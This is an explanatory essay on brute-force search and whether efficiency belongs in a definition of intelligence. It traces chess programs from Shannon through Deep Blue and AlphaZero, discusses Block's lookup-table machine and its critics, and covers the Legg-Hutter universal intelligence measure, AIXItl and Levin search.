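# Brute force and efficient intelligence: why exhaustive search does not seem intelligent, and whether efficiency belongs in the definition

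## What is brute-force search, and how much do chess programs rely on it?

Brute-force search means solving a problem by trying candidates with little or no guidance about which ones are promising. Computers are good at this and people are bad at it, because computers can try millions of candidates a second without getting tired or careless. People mostly solve hard problems some other way. This contrast has made brute force a standard example in arguments about what intelligence is, and much of the best evidence comes from chess.

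Suppose two players face the same chess position and choose the same winning move. One considered three or four lines of play, rejected most of them at a glance and worked one out in detail. The other examined several million positions and picked the move with the best score. Many people would say that only the first player understood the position, and would call the second a fast calculator. Whether that reaction reflects a real difference depends first on what the two players do differently.

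The search space is the set of all candidate solutions, such as all lines of play in a game or the 1,000 combinations of a lock with three ten-digit wheels. The branching factor is the average number of options at each step. For the lock it is ten, so each extra wheel multiplies the search space by ten. Exhaustive search is the limiting case of brute force and means examining every candidate. A heuristic is a fallible rule for choosing which candidates to examine first or skip, such as trying the lock owner's birthday first.

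### Why nobody has solved chess by exhaustive search

In principle a machine could play perfect chess. Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, gave the classic account of why, and of why this does not help, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He pointed out that both players see everything, chance plays no part once they have drawn colours, and the rules force every game to end. Every position is therefore a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw with best play. To find out which, a machine would follow every line of play to its end and then work backward.

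Shannon then estimated how long an exhaustive search would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves a side, which gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, variations. He reckoned that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives around 10¹⁰⁶ years. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, so no plausible improvement in hardware would make the search feasible.

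He also considered a dictionary that lists every possible position with the correct move beside it. It would need far fewer entries than there are possible games, because many different games pass through the same position, but he still estimated about 10⁴³.

Chess programs therefore look ahead a limited distance and then estimate. Even so, the number of positions grows quickly with depth, which programmers measure in half-moves, or plies, each a single move by one side. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, put the average branching factor of chess at about 35. At that rate, looking eight half-moves ahead, or four moves by each player, leads to 35⁸ end positions, or about 2.25 trillion.

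### How minimax and alpha-beta pruning work

A program that stops searching before the end of the game needs a rule, called an evaluation function, to score the positions where it stops. Shannon's sample function adds up each side's material (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. It then subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive score favours White and a negative score favours Black.

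Minimax carries those scores back to the present position. White wants a high score and Black wants a low one, so the program takes the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine end positions. If Black always chooses the best reply, White's three moves score +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first.

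Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Call White's moves A, B and C, and give the nine end positions some made-up scores that fit those three totals:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | What White can count on |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +5 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +3 | −6 |

The program works through the table from the top.

1. It scores all three replies to A. The lowest is +1, so White can count on at least +1.
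2. It moves on to B and scores the first reply, which gives −7. Black is free to choose that reply, so B can be worth no more than −7. White already has +1 from A, and nothing in the other two replies can rescue B. The program skips them.
3. It scores the first reply to C, which gives −6. The same reasoning applies, and the program skips the other two.

The program has scored five end positions instead of nine. Alpha and beta are two running bounds, the best score that each side can already guarantee. The program drops any line that falls outside those bounds.

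The number of positions the program scores depends heavily on the order in which it examines the moves. If it had started with B, then examined C and then A, and had come to Black's best reply last each time, it would have scored all nine positions. It would still have chosen A, because alpha-beta pruning never changes the answer that minimax gives.

The computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved how good the best case is. If the program always happens to examine the best move first, then for a tree with W moves at every position and a depth of D half-moves, the number of end positions it has to score is, as Marsland sets out,

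W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean that half of D is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. For the tiny tree this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess at eight half-moves it gives 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249. Pruning can thus cut 2.25 trillion end positions to about 3 million, a saving of roughly 750,000 to one, with no loss of accuracy.

A program can't know the best move before it searches, so programmers use heuristics to guess which moves are likely to be good. Marsland describes several, including trying captures first, starting with the capture of the most valuable piece, and giving early attention to any move that has just refuted another line. These rules are crude but work very well, and *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* puts the move ordering in real chess programs at close to perfect. So even a program that overlooks nothing within its search depth owes most of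 that depth to quick guesses about where the good moves are.

### All moves or selected moves

Before anyone had worked out alpha-beta pruning, Shannon described two ways to build a chess program. His type A strategy considers all moves to a fixed depth, while his type B strategy considers selected moves and follows them as far as necessary.

He thought type A would be slow and weak. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, so a machine that scored one every microsecond would take more than 16 minutes over each move. It would also stop searching at arbitrary points, such as halfway through an exchange of queens, when the material count is meaningless. A related fault persisted for decades. In Marsland's example, a program is bound to lose its queen but can delay the loss by giving up pawns. After four such sacrifices, the loss is more than eight half-moves away, beyond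 the reach of the program's search, so the program evaluates the position as if the queen were safe.

Shannon modeled type B on human experts. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, had shown positions to chess masters and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. In the experiment that Shannon described, the master examined 16 variations and 44 positions. Shannon proposed that a program should follow checks, captures and threats until the position became quiet. It should choose which other moves to examine with a scoring rule that got stricter as the search went deeper.

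Most early programmers followed this advice. But a selective program can throw out the one move that matters, and Marsland called this kind of pruning "error prone and dangerous". According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, by the 1970s computers were fast enough, and search algorithms efficient enough, for type A programs to overtake selective ones. At the 1980 world computer championship in Linz, Belle, which had special-purpose chess hardware, tied for first with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* treats the playoff as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge. A single playoff is weak evidence, but the rest of the field was also moving toward type A programs.

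The programs that won were only loosely "Type A", though. Marsland found in a 1986 survey that all chess programs followed one pattern. They considered every move in the first few layers of the tree, only some moves below that, and only captures and other forcing moves at the bottom. Programs differed in how sharply they narrowed the search as it went deeper.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the most famous brute-force chess player. Its designer, Hsu (1999), writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the team began by emphasising speed. One of his original goals for an earlier machine, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if something like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Deep Blue used 480 custom chess chips, which supplied most of its computing power. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives its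 speed as 200 million positions a second, against about two a second for Kasparov. It typically examined between 20 and 40 billion positions before choosing a move.

Even at this speed, plain minimax cannot search very deeply. At 35 moves per position, it can look six half-moves ahead with a budget of 40 billion positions, but a seventh would require 64 billion. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering reaches twelve on the same budget, so roughly half of the depth available to a machine like Deep Blue came from the algorithm. Reaching twelve half-moves with plain minimax would have taken about 85 million machines as fast as Deep Blue.

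Deep Blue also used selective extensions, which search some lines more deeply than others. Its designers added them to limit the damage from evaluation errors, since one badly wrong score at the end of a line can lead to a bad move. The evaluation function contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes how engines like Deep Blue are built. Strong players and programmers construct the evaluation features and tune their weights, and many further heuristics guide the alpha-beta search.

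### AlphaZero, Stockfish and human experts

The same paper introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses a neural network in place of the handmade evaluation function. For each position, the network estimates the game's result and assigns a probability to each move. Monte Carlo tree search then simulates many lines of play from the current position. The simulations favour moves that have high probabilities, have led to good positions so far and have seldom been visited in earlier simulations. The network's estimates therefore largely determine which lines the search explores. AlphaZero chooses its move from those visited most.

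DeepMind matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, an open-source engine that had won the 2016 computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. (The 2017 preprint gave 80,000 and 70 million, so these figures are approximate.) AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of the thinking time and so searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

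These ratios are good evidence that AlphaZero was more selective, but not that it needed less computation to run, because one pass through a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than one handmade evaluation. Both programs had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's specialised neural-network chips. Its training had used more than 5,000 such chips for about nine hours, though whether computation used in training should count against a player is a separate question.

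Human experts examine far fewer positions than either program. VentureBeat reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), put the number in the hundreds, and de Groot's master examined 44. These figures are all uncertain, because de Groot could count only what the master said aloud, and nobody knows how to count the moves an expert dismisses before conscious thought begins. Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's search "arguably a more humanlike approach" and traced the idea to Shannon. Even so, AlphaZero examines several hundred times as many positions in one second as Hassabis's grandmaster does in a whole turn.

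Stockfish has since moved in the same direction. Its developers added a small neural network to the evaluation function, accepting a slower search in exchange for a better judgement of each position. On much more modest hardware than DeepMind's, Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, recorded about 7.5 million positions a second for version 11 and 4.6 million for version 12, a drop of almost 40%. The loss of speed does not seem to have weakened the engine, since *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess engine of its day.

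### Chess without search

At DeepMind, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a program can play chess without looking ahead at all (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced about 15 billion scores and would have taken a single copy of the engine 8,864 days, or about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the scores. The largest version had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. During a game, it scores each legal move once, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest score.

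In fast games against people on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and memory cannot explain the result because only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. But its rating against other programs was only 2299, while Stockfish, at the setting that produced the network's training scores, reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions and programs do not, the ratings may not be comparable because people and programs rarely play each other, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do.

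"Without search" also needs qualifying. In an overwhelmingly won position, the network gives many moves nearly the same top score and can switch between them without ever finishing the game. So when its five best moves all score above 99%, the program uses Stockfish to choose the move. The network was also trained entirely on the results of Stockfish's searches.

The same experiments show roughly how much search improves play. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Leela's value network was rated 2418 without search, and the full program was rated 2858 with only 400 simulations per move. The corresponding ratings for AlphaZero were 1992 and 2470. Leela's 440-point gain means that the version with search would be expected to score about 93% of the points in a match against the version without it. A program can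 therefore play well without search by using what it has learned about evaluating positions, but even a small amount of search makes it much stronger.

Later networks may narrow the gap. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes transformers trained for playing strength instead of to imitate a search engine. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these transformers outperform their own networks of similar size while using less computation.

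### Endgame tablebases

Exhaustive search has solved chess endgames with few pieces. An endgame tablebase is a file that records the outcome, with perfect play, of every position with a given small set of pieces. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, describe the values in such tables as "unapproximated", unlike the scores of an evaluation function. To build a tablebase, a program starts from all the checkmates possible with those pieces, finds the positions from which a player can force one of them on the next move, and keeps working backward until it finds no new wins, at which point the remaining positions are draws.

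Endgame tablebases are Shannon's dictionary for a small part of the game. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set for all endings with up to seven pieces, including kings. It covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions, and according to a reply in the discussion under Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the generating program had to enumerate all of them. A player with the table can look up the position without any search or judgement, which is why philosophers have taken an interest in lookup tables.

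An eighth piece makes the job far larger, and a full game begins with 32 pieces. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Kirill Kryukov counts about 87 trillion legal positions in the largest single eight-piece ending, a fifth as many as in the whole seven-piece collection. The partial eight-piece set announced in Lichess' *Op1* takes up about 69 terabytes and covers a large share of the positions that come up in practice.

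### Brute force as a matter of degree

Outside the tablebases, every strong chess program leaves most of the search space unexamined, which can make it slow to find a winning move. In a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed endgame, White has a forced checkmate 30 half-moves deep. An exhaustive search would find it on reaching that depth. In tests for *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish 14 reached a nominal depth of 37 half-moves before it found the winning move, because its heuristics had steered it towards branches that looked more promising. The nominal depth is how far the engine followed some lines, and it cut many others much shorter.

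The phrase "brute force" was used loosely from the beginning. Shannon applied it in 1950 to his type B program, which skips most moves. He wrote that even this strategy gave the impression of relying too much on brute-force calculation and too little on logical analysis of the position. He was comparing it with a chess master, who recognises hundreds or thousands of familiar situations and calculates only the lines they suggest. He did not think a machine had to copy the master. Because a computer is fast and accurate but poor at recognition, he expected it to calculate more than a person would, though he added that "a little selection goes a long way". Deep Blue fits that description closely. It examined billions of positions for every move, and it could look as far ahead as it did only because it skipped vastly more.

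## Why does exhaustive search seem unintelligent?

Shannon's complaint that his own program calculated too much and analysed too little was an early form of an intuition many people share. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, later built a theory around this intuition and presented it in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. On their account, every problem-solver searches, and it shows intelligence by needing little search.

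### Intelligence as a saving in search

Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), divide a problem into a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates to test. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. But nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so players have to produce possible moves and examine them.

Generators differ greatly in quality. Take the equation AX + B = CX + D. One generator could produce numbers and substitute each for X until one worked, and Newell and Simon would not call it intelligent. A better one compares the equation with the form a solution must have, with X alone on one side, and removes the differences. It subtracts CX from both sides, then B, then divides by A − C, and arrives at X = (D − B)/(A − C) without taking any wrong steps.

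Newell and Simon concluded that how much a system searches does not measure its intelligence. They considered a problem hard if solving it without intelligence would take a lot of search. They noted that chess masters can get by with so little search because they recognise about 50,000 familiar patterns.

The theory also implies that exhaustive search seems unintelligent only when there was a pattern to notice. If the owner of a three-wheel lock picked the combination at random, every order of trying the 1,000 possibilities takes about 500 attempts on average, so intelligence doesn't help. Newell and Simon made the same point about any problem whose solutions are scattered at random.

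Newell and Simon gave a puzzle in which the pattern is easy to miss. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and the task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the board exactly. A program could try every arrangement and eventually establish that none works. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon would have rated any system that found this argument highly.

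*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the example of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. A person can quickly see why this is impossible. A standard logic-solving program, given the same problem as a long formula, will start trying placements. Researchers have proved that large classes of such algorithms need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

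Newell and Simon thought that brute-force search had become a much less promising route to good chess, although they knew of no theoretical reason why it should fail. That forecast did badly. In *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), Schaeffer listed the power of brute-force search among computer chess's contributions to AI, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov. This does not refute their theory, which is about what makes a system intelligent, not how well an unintelligent one can perform. It does show that reducing search matters less in practice as computers get faster.

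A more serious difficulty is that search can be hidden. Newell and Simon conceded that someone who solves the domino puzzle by thinking of colours may only have replaced a search through arrangements with a search through ways of describing the board. A system that starts with a complete list of answers also avoids search, and it fits their description of a system that knows enough, which "simply proceeds directly towards its goal".

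### A machine with every reply stored in advance

The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to attack the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else.

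English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Block imagined programmers who list them all and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. To give that party a consistent personality, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any Turing test of up to an hour.

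The table would be enormous. Block took an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. He also described a more economical version that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. The machine's own lines then add no branches, so the number of stored replies depends only on how often the judge speaks:

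| Remarks by the judge | Replies the machine must store |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 50 (about an hour) | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

A conversation of two remarks and two replies takes less than half a minute to say aloud. Even a conversation with four of each would require several billion times as many stored replies as there are atoms in the Earth.

This did not trouble Block, because he was arguing about a definition. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing conceivable could have that capacity and lack intelligence. One coherent description of something that can reply sensibly but lacks intelligence is therefore enough to refute the definition. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it.

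Block argued that the machine is not intelligent by comparing it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man looks brilliant until you find out how he does it. In the same way, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block added in a note that the machine would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced its tapes, so the copying is not what really matters. He thought the machine lacked a "richness" of information processing, which he admitted he could not define. He was happy to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

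A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. This is hard to defend, because Block assumes the programmers can prepare for anything the judge might say within the hour.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different objection to Block, which adds efficiency to the definition. Perhaps intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, the danger Newell and Simon had warned about. Block answered that this concedes his point, since the new condition concerns how the machine works internally. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until its task is over, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human brains may also use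 methods that work only on problems of limited size.

The ambiguity matters less if efficiency is a matter of degree. Aaronson puts the number of connections between neurons in the brain at about 10¹⁴. We can rank a brain as more efficient than a table with 10⁷⁵⁰ entries without saying exactly where an explosion begins.

Block had one more counterexample, a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It could run for years on the same apparatus without a combinatorial explosion, and he still thought it would not be intelligent. His case here is weaker, because many people would disagree and he acknowledged that he had room only to sketch the argument.

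### Why nobody could build the table

Several computer scientists accept Block's point about the definition but deny that it weakens the Turing test much. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) points out that the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He took an estimate that the universe can hold 10¹²⁰ bits of information and, to be generous, raised it to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about five bits a word, so even a table with 10²⁰⁰ bits could cover only conversations of up to about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

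He refined these figures in the calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). A store the size of the universe, packed as densely as he thought conceivable, could cover about 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times older, with ten times the radius, would add only 0.6 seconds. A store that big would also be useless in a conversation, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. Allowing for signal travel time lowers the limit to 27 seconds. For a sphere one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

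A machine might still get through a few conversations by luck, but Shieber calculates that luck is very unlikely to get it through many. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does well in more than three quarters of 1,000 conversations chosen at random is about 1 in 10²⁷. Real judges don't choose at random, though. They ask the sort of thing people usually ask, and programmers can prepare for that. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions, fooled people in short conversations. Block suggested that a modest table combined with such tricks might do about as well as an ordinary, easily bored person.

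Levesque (2009), in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, makes the complexity argument with arithmetic. He was answering the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese but replies fluently in it by following a book of instructions. In Levesque's version, a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the totals.

Two books would help someone add twenty numbers. Book A lists the total for every possible list, so its user is only looking up answers. But it needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10¹⁰⁰. Book B is a pamphlet with a table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. He thinks any book small enough to exist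 would have to take the numbers apart and combine the results in a similar way. If nobody can fake a twenty-number sum by lookup, he sees no reason to think unrestricted conversation would be easier to fake.

In the general form of this argument, as Aaronson describes it, if a compact, efficient program could pass the Turing test, we would have to explain how it managed in so little space. The natural explanation is that it represents abstract ideas and can learn and reason. Some people go further and hold that its compactness is what makes it a mind, a view Aaronson finds interesting but declines to endorse.

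Behaviour can therefore count as evidence of intelligence again. If a machine fits inside a building and can hold a long, varied conversation, we can be confident that it is not reading its replies from a complete table. It may still be doing something that few people would call thinking, and the argument is of little help in two situations.

The first is a narrow task. Levesque accepts that a table for adding just two ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries, which he put at the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. He also accepts that memorising the table would not amount to knowing how to add. A table for seven-piece chess endgames needs far fewer entries and already exists, so perfect play in those endgames is not evidence of anything better than lookup.

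Exhaustive search uses a small program that runs for a long time, whereas Block's machine uses vast memory to save time. Shieber's condition limits only storage, so a compact program that tries every possibility would satisfy it. People can usually recognize such a program by how long it takes to answer.

### Do people just move the goalposts?

A less flattering explanation of the intuition is that people may call a feat intelligent while it is mysterious and stop as soon as they know how a machine does it. If so, any method would seem less intelligent once somebody had explained it, and the low opinion of exhaustive search would have little to do with search itself.

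The best evidence for this comes from chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat every human player, and that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). In February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in an article published in The Spokesman-Review, adding that he now realised it didn't.

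Others reacted this way too. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling his students that computers would not challenge the best humans for many years. Deep Blue won the second match a year later, and he noticed many people rushing to explain that the machine was not actually intelligent.

Yet Hofstadter's change of mind was reasonable. He kept his standard for intelligence and revised his opinion of whether chess tests it. Deep Blue showed that playing great chess doesn't require a general mind. It had been natural to suppose that it did, because great human players can also talk about poetry.

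Some critics had also objected to brute force long before it succeeded. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, liked to call chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy (1989) credits the phrase to the Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod. He wanted chess to reveal how thinking works. *John McCarthy and computer chess*, a Usenet post by mclure (1981) written 16 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, reports a dinner at which McCarthy said he had become dissatisfied as programs came to contain less "AI" and more brute force. McCarthy had already raised doubts about lookup in 1956, in a passage written with Shannon that Shieber quotes. They observed that a machine with a complete dictionary of replies would satisfy Turing's definition without matching our usual idea of thinking.

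Knowing the method does not always make a solution seem less intelligent, either. Someone who learns how the colour argument settles the domino puzzle is likely to think more highly of whoever found it. Newell and Simon explained every step of their equation-solver and still credited it with "considerable intelligence". People's opinion falls when they learn that the method was a poor one, as with the man who copied the grandmasters' moves.

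The sceptics have a point about consistency, because no machine will ever pass if a critic can declare after each success that the task never needed intelligence. Even Block wasn't sure what he would say if scientists discovered that human brains work like his machine, and he allowed that he might have to call the machine intelligent. The remedy is to state the standard beforehand and apply it fairly. Deep Blue skipped nearly all of the search space, so by Newell and Simon's standard it deserves some credit, which critics deny it when they call it "just brute force".

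### Four cases

If the intuition does reflect something real, the obvious candidates are efficiency, generality, novelty and understanding. Efficiency means getting answers with few resources. Generality means handling many kinds of problem, and novelty means handling kinds that nobody prepared the system for. Understanding is harder to define, but Newell and Simon suggest a workable definition, which is finding and using the structure in a problem.

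Comparing a pocket calculator, Block's table and a human expert is enough to distinguish most of these explanations. A fourth case, universal program search, runs every possible program until one produces an answer that passes the test. Given unlimited time, it would solve any problem that has a checkable answer, but all except the simplest would take longer than the age of the universe.

| | Pocket calculator | Giant lookup table | Universal program search | Human expert |
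|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected verdict** | Not intelligent | Not intelligent | Not intelligent | Intelligent |
| **Efficient?** | Yes | In time, but not in memory | No | Yes |
| **General?** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Finds and uses structure?** | Uses it only | No | No | Yes |
| **Copes with novelty?** | No | No | Yes, eventually | Yes |

Efficiency alone does not make a machine intelligent. A calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any mathematician, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, use the same example to show that fast, efficient computation does not imply sentience. Efficiency still affects how people compare machines that are not intelligent. The parable *Artificial Addition* describes a world in which calculators work from giant tables of arithmetical facts typed in by experts.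 A real calculator is a better design, and it seems closer to knowing arithmetic.

If generality were the test of intelligence, the lookup table would pass because it can talk about anything, and universal program search would pass because it is as general as a method can be. If novelty were the test, the table would correctly fail, since somebody anticipated every remark it will ever answer. But program search would still pass, because it can find solutions that nobody has thought of.

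Understanding fits all four verdicts if it includes finding the structure as well as using it. The calculator uses the structure of arithmetic, much as Levesque's Book B does, but its designers found that structure. A lack of understanding may well be what people object to in exhaustive search. Understanding is hard to measure, though, because an observer usually has to infer it from the other three. We credit the expert with understanding largely because the expert answers quickly, handles unrehearsed questions and can turn to a related subject.

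Requiring both efficiency and generality also classifies every case correctly, as does requiring both efficiency and novelty. AlphaZero would help to decide between these two combinations, since it can handle chess positions that nobody has seen before but plays only board games. But people disagree about whether it is intelligent.

Defining intelligence as efficiency with generality correctly excludes Block's table only if efficiency includes memory use as well as time. If only time counts, the table is as efficient as the expert, and since it is also general, it would count as intelligent. Šekrst and Skansi hold that a table like this computes answers without really solving problems, because somebody did all the work beforehand.

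## How can a definition of intelligence count the cost of thinking?

A definition of intelligence that includes both generality and efficiency has to score an agent on many kinds of problem, measure the resources it uses, and combine the two figures. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter developed the best-known way to do the scoring and deliberately left out the other two steps. Several later attempts to account for the resources used in thinking start from their formula.

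### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, but an agent that notices a bias can earn more by changing its guess.

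Their formula adds up the agent's rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward on offer never exceeds 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The weighted total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

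Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial can fit the same four numbers and give 58 next, but in the real world that answer would usually be wrong.

Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because it collects rewards in only one fairly complex environment. They rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of the reward that followed each action and usually repeats the action that worked best. That program could never play decent chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

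The formula penalizes slow learning, because an agent that needs a thousand rounds to spot a biased coin misses rewards that a quicker learner would have collected. But it does not penalize computation. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment does not change until the agent acts, so an agent could calculate for a century between tosses without lowering its score. Block's lookup table would therefore get full credit for whatever it achieved.

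Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Υ also depends on the programming language used to measure the descriptions, and Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only with constraints on that choice. In practice, researchers have to use a sample or a substitute. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), for example, replaces the infinite sum with scores on a finite list of weighted tasks.

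### What free computation allows

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible universal intelligence. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that fits its observations and gives the simpler ones more weight. It then works through all the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is the extreme case of exhaustive search, and no computer could run it.

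Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each of them at most *t* steps per turn. As Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes it, the procedure has two stages:

1. Before its first action, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs that some proof shows will never overstate the reward they expect.
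2. On every turn, it runs all the programs it has kept. Each one proposes an action and states the reward it expects, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest figure.

Hutter proved that, judged by these stated rewards, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof. But each turn takes on the order of 2^*l* × *t* steps. Suppose *l* is 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, and *t* is only 1,000 steps. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 million years to choose one action. The preparatory search through proofs would typically take even longer.

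In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2021) calls this a brute-force search through computer programs. He suggests that a practical system could do something similar by replacing brute force with heuristics suited to the goals and environments it actually meets.

Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973, is the original form of the universal program search among the four cases above. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes how it works. The search runs in rounds, each with twice the time budget of the one before. A program *l* bits long gets 2^(−*l*) of the round's budget, so each extra bit halves the time it gets. The search stops when a program produces an answer that passes the check.

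If the best program for the problem has length *l* and takes time *t*, including the check, Levin search finishes in less than 2^(*l*+1) × *t*. Theorists call this optimal because the multiplier stays the same however large the problem grows, but the multiplier is enormous. For a 50-bit program that takes a microsecond, the limit is about 71 years. For a 100-bit program that takes equally long, it is about 8 × 10¹⁶ years, several million times the age of the universe.

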